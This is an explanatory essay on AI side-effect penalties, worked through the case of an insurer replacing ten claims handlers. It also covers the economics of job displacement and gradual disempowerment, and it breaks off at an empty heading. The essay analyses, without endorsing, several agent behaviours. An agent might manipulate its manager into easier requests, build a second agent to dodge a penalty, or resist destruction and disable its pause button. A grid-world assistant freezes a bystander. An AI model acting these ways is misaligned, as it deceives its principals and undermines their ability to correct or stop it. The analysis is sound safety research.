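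A typicality test would not help the handlers either. They lose their posts in nearly every way of replacing a claims team, so the test would exempt that loss as too hard to separate from the task. It would exempt less under the request to halve costs, since a company can save money in many ways.

The entry also lists consequences that a good measure would have to classify correctly as minor or major. The minor ones include patients noticing their cure, the world's population rising and hospital incomes dropping. The major ones include a release of radioactivity and nanomachines that eat bystanders. If hospital incomes dropped, some hospital staff would presumably lose their jobs. Yudkowsky wrote this when work on the problem consisted mainly of preliminary suggestions by Stuart Armstrong, so lost livelihoods were treated as permissible from early on. The entry gives no separate argument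 for permitting them.

Armstrong and Levinstein offer a narrower exemption. In their example, the owners of an AI want it to make them rich with stock market advice. If their fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares only worlds that contain this announcement:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, A) − P(V_w | ¬X, A)|

Here X means that the AI was on, A is the announcement, and V_w lists the values of a very large set of chosen variables in world w. In the comparison worlds, the AI was off and a random message happened to make the owners rich. The owners are rich in both cases, so the penalty doesn't count their wealth.

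For the pink car, comparing against a world where the car is pink although the agent was off works better than exempting everything downstream. In that world, somebody probably used ordinary paint. The neighbors notice the car there too, but nothing replicates, so the nanomachines would still count toward the penalty.

At the insurer, the announcement might be that the handover is complete. If that announcement were made in a world without this agent, a rival system would probably hold the ten posts, and the handlers would have left there too. The penalty therefore doesn't count their displacement at all, even if no rival was likely to appear. It could still count harm from this agent's own methods, such as a file format that leads to two people in complaints losing their jobs. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to have a reasonable probability, because otherwise the comparison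 world may be strange. For the first agent able to do claims handlers' work, that probability might be too low.

### The breakfast that swings an election

Armstrong and Levinstein also discuss effects that are large but unpredictable. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should not count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They therefore look for measures based on what someone could predict in advance from knowing that the AI was on.

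This exemption does not depend on the request. It does not cover the handlers' loss of their posts, because anyone who knows that the agent will take over ten posts can predict that ten people will lose them. If one of the ten then moved to another town and cast the deciding vote in its election, the result of that election would be exempt.

As an agent's forecasts improve, more effects may count toward its penalty. An agent that knew the voter well enough to foresee the effect of the apricots would have to count the election. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent with very detailed predictions may find an impact in almost everything it could do, and so have a stronger incentive to do nothing. For the insurer's agent, better forecasts might add the handlers' later difficulties to the penalty, unless another exemption removed them.

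### Reporting large impacts to the principal

If no formula can sort the consequences, a person might do it. The entry *low impact* suggests that the agent could tell its operators about all its large impacts, in order of size. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. They think this could help particularly when the task reward conflicts with the penalty, as it does for every post at the insurer.

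People can check only a limited number of items. One commenter on the entry imagines ten checkers, each able to make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. That is 440 checks a day, so a catastrophic effect ranked 1,000th on the list would go unchecked. Another commenter is more hopeful about training an agent to predict which changes people would call problematic, since an agent that can recognize a big change can at least treat it as possibly important.

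The handlers' displacement would be near the top of the list, and the manager reading it would already know about the displacement, having asked for it. The manager would presumably approve. If approval removes the posts from the penalty, the principal has granted the exemption that the formula did not contain. If it does not, whether the agent takes the posts still depends on β.

Companies that deploy language models already divide the work in much this way. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while controlling real-world side effects. Under the *Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to follow user and developer instructions unless these fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Its examples of harmful instructions are requests for self-harm instructions and for advice that would help someone commit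 a violent act, neither of which resembles an ordinary staff reduction.

A report could still change the outcome if the manager had overlooked something. The two posts in complaints would appear on the list, and the manager might tell the agent to keep the old file format. The flood expert's post is a harder case, because under the stepwise baseline it would be listed with the same 0.1 as the other nine, and the manager could easily approve all ten together.

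## Whose abilities the penalty measures

The post count measures the handlers' posts directly, but relative reachability and attainable utility depend on what the agent can do. If the handlers lose their posts without the agent losing any ability, the penalty from either of these two may be zero under every baseline.

### The two formulas

Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2018 paper, begin with how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

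Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. In the undiscounted version, γ is 1, so the number of steps does not affect reachability.

Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over the set S of all states, where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline:

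d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to this sum. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set 𝓡 of other reward functions that the agent might have had. If V_r(s) is the most that the agent could earn under reward r from state s, then

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

This version counts gains as well as losses, though a designer can use either rule with either measure.

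Both formulas take the maximum over the agent's own policies. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because the measures compare two worlds by what the agent could attain in each. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables is not indexical, so it would register the handlers' loss if the list included them.

### One post changes hands

In an example with two states, either the handler or the agent holds a single post, and the agent can take it or hand it back in one step. The table gives the deviation after the agent has taken the post, relative to a baseline in which the handler still has it.

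| Case | Undiscounted, losses only | γ = 0.9, losses only | γ = 0.9, any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could hand the post back | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| The handler has left for good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| The states record only whether claims get paid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, undiscounted reachability gives a penalty of zero because the agent can still reach both states. This holds whether or not the agent ever hands the post back, and even though the handler cannot take it back. Discounting adds a small penalty for the one step it would take to return the post.

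A more capable agent can reverse more of what it does. If it could recruit and train a new assessor within a few months, even an assessor's permanent departure would count as reversible, provided that the states record only that someone holds the post. More generally, Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful enough agent can act with great impact and still keep its ability to reach its goals. A reachability penalty therefore restrains an agent less as the agent becomes more powerful.

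The zeros in the last row come from how the world is described. If the states record only claims, the actual state and the baseline are identical, so every deviation measure between them is zero.

Even when every departure is permanent and the states record all ten posts, relative reachability treats the handlers very unequally. Ten posts with two possible holders each make 1,024 states. Once k handlers have left for good, the agent can reach only 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ of these, so the undiscounted deviation from a baseline with all ten handlers is

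1 − 2⁻ᵏ

The first departure adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. With the stepwise baseline, these add up to 0.999, almost the same as the 1.0 from the post count. But an agent asked to take over one post would incur about half the penalty of an agent asked to take over all ten. Larger requests therefore incur a smaller penalty per post, which is odd for a measure that Krakovna and colleagues designed to penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one. They suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That could correct the imbalance, but only if some of the feedback concerned the handlers.

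### The agent's gain in place of the handler's loss

An attainable utility penalty can be positive for the takeover even though it doesn't measure the handler's abilities. Suppose the two auxiliary rewards depend on one disputed claim. One gives 1 point if the company approves the claim, and the other gives 1 point if the company refuses it. Before the takeover, the handler decides, and the agent can persuade the handler to make either decision 60% of the time. Afterwards, the agent makes the decision itself.

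| Auxiliary reward | Agent before | Agent after | Handler before | Handler after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| For refusal | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The measure uses only the agent's columns. If it counts only losses, the deviation is zero, because the agent has lost nothing. If it counts any difference, the deviation is 0.4, the agent's gain in authority. It would still be 0.4 if the company had promoted the handler to a better job. If the agent had got the handler dismissed and the decision went to a manager the agent could persuade just as often, the deviation would be zero.

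Alexander Turner's original post on the idea, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, suggests that a bad impact is intuitively a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. Turner considered measuring what humanity can attain, but found this complicated and argued that using the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy leads to better behavior. An agent that turns the planet into paperclips can do little else with it afterwards, so its ability to achieve other goals falls along with everyone else's. An agent that gains power over the world can achieve more of almost any goal, and Turner deliberately penalized such gains too by using the absolute difference.

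The proxy works well if the agent and the people around it gain and lose together, or if the agent's gain is itself the danger. A handover at an insurer is a small gain for the agent and a large loss for one person, and the two amounts are unrelated.

An agent may also be able to avoid the penalty on gains. Naiff and Goel summarize Stuart Armstrong's argument that it can build a second agent, outside its control, and let that one acquire the power. The first agent's own abilities hardly change. At the insurer, the second agent would hold the ten posts, and the first would incur almost no penalty for the takeover. An agent penalized only for losses of ability has no reason to do this, since it could gain the posts itself without penalty.

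Turner acknowledged a limit of the proxy in an online exchange with the researcher Koen Holtman. If the agent's actions break a vase on the other side of the planet, its attainable values don't change, because the vase is too far away to affect its options. A handler's career can be just as irrelevant to the agent's options, even if the handler sits in the next room. Holtman replied that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when at least two parties with different goals share an environment, so the model must contain at least two players. Turner thought a minimal design could do without such a model if the AI did not gain much power for itself. Holtman then explained that the designers may need the richer model to define and measure safety, even if the agent's reward never refers to it. The insurer's case supports Holtman, since the two columns for the handler cannot be written down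 in a model with one player.

### Counting the goals that other agents lose

A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter robots cannot. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use this example in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* to explain why they measure effects on other agents. They work with symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions from a known initial state to a goal.

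A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have achieved some goal by its own actions from the initial state, but can no longer do so once the first agent has carried out its plan. A plan's score is the weighted number of such losses over a list of agents and goals that the designer supplies. A policy side effect is a weaker kind of loss, in which the other agent's existing way of reaching its goal stops working, though another way may remain.

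Their main illustration is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oil. On the direct route, the truck cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a better plan uses this to let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain by a new path. This lowers the score for lost goals from 3 to 1.

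Klassen and colleagues tested the method on this problem and eleven others, adapted from three standard planning domains (zenotravel, floortile and storage). They compared ordinary plans with plans that minimized all changes to the world, plans that minimized lost policies and plans that minimized lost goals. The table shows the results for three of the problems.

| Problem | Goals lost: ordinary plan | Goals lost: fewest changes | Goals lost: goal-preserving plan | Planning time: ordinary | Planning time: goal-preserving |
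|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Floortile, first version | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 s | 56.4 s |
| Storage, third version | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 s | 16.2 s |

Minimizing change did not reliably protect other agents. In the truck problem it cut the number of changes from 17 to 13, but all three goals remained unreachable. In the floortile problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. At least in these small domains, minimizing change is a poor substitute for checking what other agents can still do. However, only five of the twelve ordinary plans blocked any goal, and three of those five came from versions of the same storage problem.

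Klassen and colleagues informally define a side effect as a change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By that definition, the handlers' loss of their posts is not a side effect of "replace the claims team". But the paper's formal definition of a goal side effect does not exempt prescribed changes. If the list includes each handler's goal of deciding claims in their own post, the takeover adds ten to the score, regardless of who asked for it.

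The score still would not stop the takeover, because it only ranks plans that achieve the first agent's goal, and every plan for replacing the team loses the same ten goals. The method has no weight β to raise, because the task always comes first. It could make a difference if the task were "process claims at half the cost" and one of the available plans kept all ten handlers on for a fifth of their hours. That plan would lose none of the ten goals, so the planner would prefer it to dismissals.

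The penalty also depends on how the designer words the handlers' goals. If the goal is to earn a salary, a handler who can find another job can still achieve it and has lost only the old way of doing so. The same takeover could therefore score ten if the penalty counts lost policies and zero if it counts lost goals.

### A reward that includes other people's returns

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, bring the same idea into reinforcement learning, where the agent can weigh its task against the effect on others. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward for the future returns it leaves to those who act after it. In the simplest version, its reward on reaching a final state s′ is

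α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward. Each V is a value function that gives the future return someone could expect from s′, and P(V) is its probability. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own reward if α₁ = 0.

They tested the design in a grid world inspired by Minecraft, in which agents collect wood and a hammer to make a box in a factory. The factory has only one key. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. The first received a share α₂ of the second's reward, and the second followed a fixed routine.

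| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile if α₂ is above 1/90. If the first agent lets the second go first, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so α₂ has to be above 1. This is the same kind of comparison as the one between β and the task reward, except that the loss weighed against the first agent's reward is another agent's.

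In the insurer example, the design makes no exception for requested effects. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per post, α₁ is 1, there is no discounting, and each handler's expected return falls by 5 points. If only the handlers count, the agent declines the posts once α₂ is above 0.2, so the design can prevent requested displacement. It may not do so if the company's return also counts. If the company gains 6 points per post, the sum over everyone rises by 1 and the agent takes the posts at any positive α₂.

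Two variants prevent this compensation. One considers only the value function with the lowest return. The other replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), the value at the start, so that only losses count. With this second variant, the company's 6 points no longer count and the threshold is 0.2 again. Alamdari and colleagues admit that the agent might still cause harm and then do just enough good to balance it. A severance payment that restored a handler's expected return would be an example. Many people would consider that outcome reasonable, though some handlers would disagree.

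The coefficients can also differ between people. In one example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The acting agent walks through the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0 and goes around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent builds a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces the third agent to take the longer path. Somebody has to choose these coefficients, and Alamdari and colleagues concede that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They also leave open how an agent would learn realistic value functions for the people around it.

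A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), describes the aim as contributing to the social welfare of the collective. This could be worse for the handlers than the loss-only variant, because the collective also includes an insurer's policyholders, who far outnumber the handlers.

### What happens to bystanders when an assistant helps one person

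Some designs avoid the question of people's goals by measuring people's influence. One such measure is empowerment, the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions carry about the state of the world some steps later. If a handler is equally likely to approve or refuse a claim, and the decision stands, the handler has 1 bit of influence over it. If the agent decides the claim regardless of what the handler recommends, the handler has none. The company can still approve or refuse the claim in both cases, so a measure of which outcomes remain possible would be the same.

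Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to bystanders when an assistant serves a single user. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square and get a new goal when they reach it. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received any reward for helping the bystander.

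The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each of four sets of abilities. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if it left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did. The table shows how often this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
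| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives was significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and used freezing to remove it. The other assistant already assumed a randomly moving bystander when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene. More ability did not always mean more harm, because an assistant that could move any box could often help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

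Some of these figures depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never has a goal in that corner. An assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box there counts as a loss to the bystander. It would not count as a loss if the comparison were with an idle assistant.

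Yang and colleagues' measure would count a handler's loss of influence after a takeover even though the user requested it. But they calculated the measure after training, so it didn't affect what the assistants did. In a preliminary test, they also rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The conflict between the user's and the bystander's interests would be sharper for the insurer's request, because the insurer has asked for the handlers' jobs to be taken over, whereas the user's goals in the grid seldom require the bystander to lose anything.

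Empowerment can also miss the loss of an option. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it stays the same if the agent removes one option and adds another. If the company moved a flood assessor to a desk job with equally many choices, the assessor's empowerment would not change, despite twenty years spent learning the old job.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models with a rule for how much an assistant should write. The assistant completes text that another language model can predict, and stops when the likelihood of the completion falls below a threshold. The person then makes the design decisions and leaves the routine code to the assistant. In a claims department, such an assistant would fill in forms and leave the flood assessment to the expert. But it would do the entire job of a handler who copies figures between two systems all day, because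 all of that work is predictable.

### Balancing power across many people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an agent should have human power as its objective, with no separate task reward. They continue the work in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they note that relative reachability and attainable utility take the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. Their own measure starts with C_g, the discounted probability that a person attains a possible goal g. The person's power in bits is

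I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

They recommend ζ = 2, which favors goals that the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose among 32 goals with certainty has 5 bits. The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where h ranges over people and ξ sets how much the measure favors those with the least power. The agent does not need to know what anyone actually wants, since the sum covers all the goals that a person might have.

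Suppose losing a post halves a handler's attainable goals from 32 to 16, and ξ = 1. The handler's term in the sum rises from 1/32 to 1/16, which lowers P. A manager with 10 bits contributes only 1/1,024, so no gain by that manager could make up for the handler's loss. This seems a strong protection against a powerful principal.

It is much weaker against small gains by many people. If cheaper insurance gives each policyholder with 5 bits another hundredth of a bit, 145 policyholders are enough to offset one handler's fall from 5 bits to 4. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others, starting from 1 bit each, can never compensate for taking away one person's last bit. With ξ = 1, this guarantee covers gains by only one other person. Covering nine others would require a ξ of about 3.3, and even then the same small gain to about 400 policyholders, far fewer than most insurers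 have, would offset the handler's loss.

An order from the company has some force in this design but no special status. Heitzig and Potham show that their agent would ask for confirmation and then obey, because a person who could never get an order carried out would have less power. With a 10% rate of human error and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would ask for one confirmation. The proof concerns one person alone with the agent. If a manager's order took power away from ten handlers, the agent would have to weigh the manager's power to give such orders against the handlers' losses, and it could refuse.

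The 2025 paper's experiment does not test such a conflict either. A robot shares a small grid with one person, who stands behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go.

An agent may also resist being stopped once people depend on it. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to let people pause it in most cases, but to prevent its own destruction, since people who rely on it would lose power permanently. It may also disable the pause button if a pause would reduce their power too much. Once the insurer's agent holds all ten posts, stopping it would leave the claims unpaid, so completing the takeover gives the agent a reason to resist. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small probability that it will start to act at random or against people's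 power. It would then have a reason to keep some handlers who can work without it.

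## Whether displacement that was asked for should count

Designers could make the handlers' loss count by using a measure that includes other people's goals, and some of these measures could even stop the takeover. Designers still have reason to leave the loss out, because the insurer has already decided and lost jobs are a matter for law and policy. They also have reason to include it, because the handlers never agreed and many such requests together may do harm that no single request does.

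### The insurer has already decided

An insurer that asks an agent to displace ten posts understands what it is requesting. If the penalty outweighs the reward for fulfilling the request, the agent won't carry out a decision made by the people who run the company and answer for what it does. The company would presumably buy a different agent, so the penalty would make this one useless without saving any posts.

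Such a penalty could also affect what the agent does before anyone makes the request. The entry *low impact* warns that an agent planning across several tasks may have an incentive to influence its programmers to choose tasks with less impact. Suppose the insurer's agent gets one task at a time, and on Friday evening it predicts that the manager will ask it on Monday to take over the ten posts. The manager is also considering a smaller job, sorting the archive, which earns 3 points and takes nobody's post. The takeover earns 10 points and has a total deviation of 1.0 under the stepwise baseline, so it leaves the agent with 10 − β points.

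| β | Score if asked for the takeover | Score if asked for the archive | Response to the takeover request | Request the agent gains from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Takes all ten posts | Takeover |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | Takes all ten posts | Takeover |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | Takes all ten posts | Archive |
| 12 | 0 | 3 | Declines | Archive |

At β = 8 the agent would do as it was told on Monday, but it gains a point if the manager asks for the archive instead, so it might exaggerate the difficulty of flood claims or leave a favorable cost estimate out of its report. This persuasion doesn't change the post count, because the handlers stay where they are. The handlers might be glad of the result, but the agent would have the same incentive to talk the manager out of any large request, including one to reopen thousands of wrongly refused claims.

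Exempting requested effects doesn't solve the problem. The exemption amounts to setting β to zero for the ten posts, so the agent gains 7 points if the manager asks for the takeover instead of the archive, which gives it a reason to talk the manager into replacing the handlers. The entry *low impact* makes the related point that programmers who can approve consequences in advance would have to build the agent so that it does not prefer to get their approval. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky traces the difficulty to instruction-following in general. An agent that follows its users' instructions will by default expect more success if the instructions are easier, so it has a reason to influence what they ask for with or without a penalty.

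The same difficulty applies to everything people do in response to the agent. If the penalty includes their reactions, the agent has a reason to prevent them, and researchers call such an agent "clingy". If the penalty leaves their reactions out, the agent can get people to make the large change for it. At the insurer, it could write a memo that persuades the managers to dismiss the whole team, and then move into the ten empty posts. The agent's penalty would be zero because the managers would have caused the displacement.

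In the example, only β = 7 leaves the agent indifferent between the two requests, and a different pair of tasks would need a different value. A designer could instead try to stop the agent from planning beyond its current task, or train it separately not to influence its principal. Without a safeguard like these, the insurer's request is poor evidence of what the insurer would have wanted without the agent's influence.

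How much a request should count also depends on whether the designer trusts the principal more than the impact measure. An agent that serves one careful operator has little reason to question large requests. A supplier that sells the same agent to thousands of companies can't trust them all equally, and may want a limit that no customer can remove.

### Lost jobs as a matter for law and policy

Someone can care about the handlers and still think an impact penalty is the wrong way to help them. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as one kind of accident, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that can result from poor design. They strongly support work on economics and policy but set it aside as a separate class of problem. Turner's penalty on an agent's gains instead targets the agent's own pursuit of power.

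Nobody decides to have an accident or to let software seize power, so the agent's design may be the only place to prevent either. If managers dismiss ten workers, however, they have made a decision and can be held responsible for it. Governments already have tools for such decisions, including notice periods, severance pay and taxes.

A distinction from economics supports this division of labor. Economists call a harm or benefit to outsiders an externality, and since Jacob Viner's work in the early 1930s they have distinguished two kinds. Some externalities are direct, as when a factory's pollution damages its surroundings. Others, called pecuniary externalities, work only through prices. When city-dwellers buy second homes in a village, for example, they harm young villagers by raising house prices, but the sellers gain what the buyers lose. In the textbook case, where markets work well,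 a pecuniary externality moves money from some people to others without making society poorer overall.

The handlers' loss looks like the villagers' loss. Suppose a handler who earned 60,000 a year finds another job at 50,000, and the agent does the old work for 3,000 a year. The handler loses 10,000 a year and the company saves 57,000, so together they are 47,000 better off, and the company could compensate the handler in full. The agent's new file format is more like pollution, because it leaves two people who work in complaints unable to read files they were using. On this view, the penalty should count the damage from the format and ignore the loss of the ten posts.

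The calculation assumes that the handler finds the new job immediately. Beraja and Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* models workers for whom moving to new work is slow and borrowing is limited. Firms do not take into account that automation lowers these workers' incomes early in the transition, when they cannot borrow enough to get by. Firms therefore automate too much, and the government has reason to slow automation on efficiency grounds, even if it has no preference for redistribution. In the quantitative version of the model, the optimal policy raises welfare by 4%. Slower automation still brings important gains when the government also provides generous social insurance.

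A loss that passes through prices can therefore be a real loss to society, so the economists' distinction does not justify ignoring the handlers. It may still be right to address their loss outside the agent, since the policy Beraja and Zorzi study is a tax on automation.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also proposes a tax, for a different reason. Displaced workers have less to spend, and part of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms. Suppose there are N firms and automating a task reduces total demand by ℓ. The firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss, and the tax charges it for the share that falls on its rivals:

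τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With ten firms and a loss of 1,000 per task, the firm bears 100 itself and pays 900 in tax.

This tax resembles a penalty weight, since both penalize each unit of change. But every firm pays the tax, and the government can give the revenue to the workers who lost their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* favors this over a rebate for firms, which would leave those workers uncompensated. Raising an impact penalty collects no money from the insurer, so there is none to give the handlers.

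If the matter is left to policy, governments may not act, or may act too late. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Existing rules therefore add to the incentive to replace people. Companies that profit from doing so can also spend some of the profit lobbying against new rules.

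### The handlers did not agree

Amodei and colleagues also suggest a wider purpose for the penalty than preventing accidents. Later in the paper, they call avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which is what they really care about. They write that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. Ideally, an agent would understand the other people around it and not harm their interests. By this standard, the handlers' objections matter even though the insurer has none.

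A homeowner can authorize a builder to remove a wall inside the house, but if the neighbors own half the wall, they must agree too. Similarly, the insurer can decide to spend less on claims or change how it processes them, but it cannot consent on the handlers' behalf to their losing their livelihoods. Freelance assessors who let an agent write their reports are giving up their own work, so they can consent to it. An exemption that depends only on whether the principal asked would treat the insurer and the assessors alike.

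But ordinary economic life often harms people who have not agreed to it. A new bakery takes customers from the old one without asking, and a company can change its cleaning contractor without the cleaners' permission. The handlers also signed contracts that allow the insurer to end their employment with notice, so they arguably accepted this risk. Refusing the takeover would also affect people who had no say, such as policyholders who would have paid less for their insurance.

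A penalty can count the handlers' loss without giving them a veto. But the designer still has to decide what the handlers are entitled to, because the penalty would compare their situation with that. If they are entitled to keep their posts throughout the ten quarters, the total in the ten-post model is 5.5. If they are entitled only to two quarters' notice and get none, each loses two quarters, for a total of 2.0. If they get their full notice, the total is zero. The same ten people leave in all three cases. Contracts and labor law offer one answer to what the company owes them, though a flood assessor with twenty years' service might reasonably think it too little.

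A penalty on losses that people have not accepted would at least give the agent a reason to ask them. If four handlers would gladly leave for a year's pay, the agent could start with those four posts. But it would also gain by pressuring the other six until they signed, which is the same problem as with the manager.

### The sum of many requests

All three answers so far would be much the same if only one insurer in the world ever replaced its handlers. *Gradual Disempowerment* is concerned with what happens when most organizations do something similar. Its argument has six steps:

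1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
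5. Problems in one system can worsen another, for example when companies use their wealth to influence policy.
6. If these systems drift away from human interests together, people may lose the power to command resources or influence outcomes, and even to meet their basic needs.

The second step is the least familiar, because no one has seen these systems run without people. Workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and the money they earn lets them influence what the economy produces. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

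Claims handlers have a little of this power too. If a manager told them to refuse valid claims, some would object, and one might call a journalist. If the company replaced them with an agent that did whatever its principal asked, it would no longer need their cooperation. Severance pay could replace a handler's lost wages, but it would not restore this check on the company.

If the argument is right, exempting requested effects leaves out the changes that matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the drift can continue while each AI system follows its instructions, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Taxing AI and supporting people from the proceeds may not be enough either, because people would then depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer need their work for its revenue.

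*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loss inside institutions. Human deliberation looks slow and costly beside an algorithm, so institutions bypass it, and their capacity for judgment weakens each time they do. Eventually, people still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest decisions. After the takeover, the insurer's manager could still overrule the agent on a flood claim, but nobody left in the department could advise the manager on whether to do it.

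### How people rate the delegation they chose

For the sum to grow large, people have to keep delegating even when it costs them some control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

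The ratings covered three ways a conversation might disempower the user. The AI could encourage false beliefs, the user could let it make moral judgments, or the user could hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and seemed to send them almost unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% about software development. These figures measure risk, since it is seldom clear from a transcript what a user values. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, and think the true rate is probably higher.

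To see whether users liked these conversations, they analyzed more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgment or taken an action against their own values | Substantially below average |

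Users often expressed regret in the conversations in the last row. Some wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". People may therefore approve of delegation at the time and change their minds only if they notice what they have lost. A user who has adopted a false belief may never notice.

The ratings are only suggestive, because they come from users who chose to give feedback and we don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If so, the users got what they wanted, which would support letting the principal decide.

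Developers often train AI assistants with a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. On these prompts, at least, training for general helpfulness and harmlessness would not have corrected the problem.

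The study has no comparable evidence about people in the handlers' position. It measures risk to the users who delegate, and those users also give the ratings. At the insurer, the manager delegates and the handlers lose their posts, but only the manager would have a thumbs-down button. If the manager planned the takeover with Claude, understood the facts and acted on sincere values, the conversation could score "none" on all three scales. Sharma and colleagues leave to future work the questions of how users may disempower others through AI and how AI may narrow the range of actions open to people.

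### Whether people would resist

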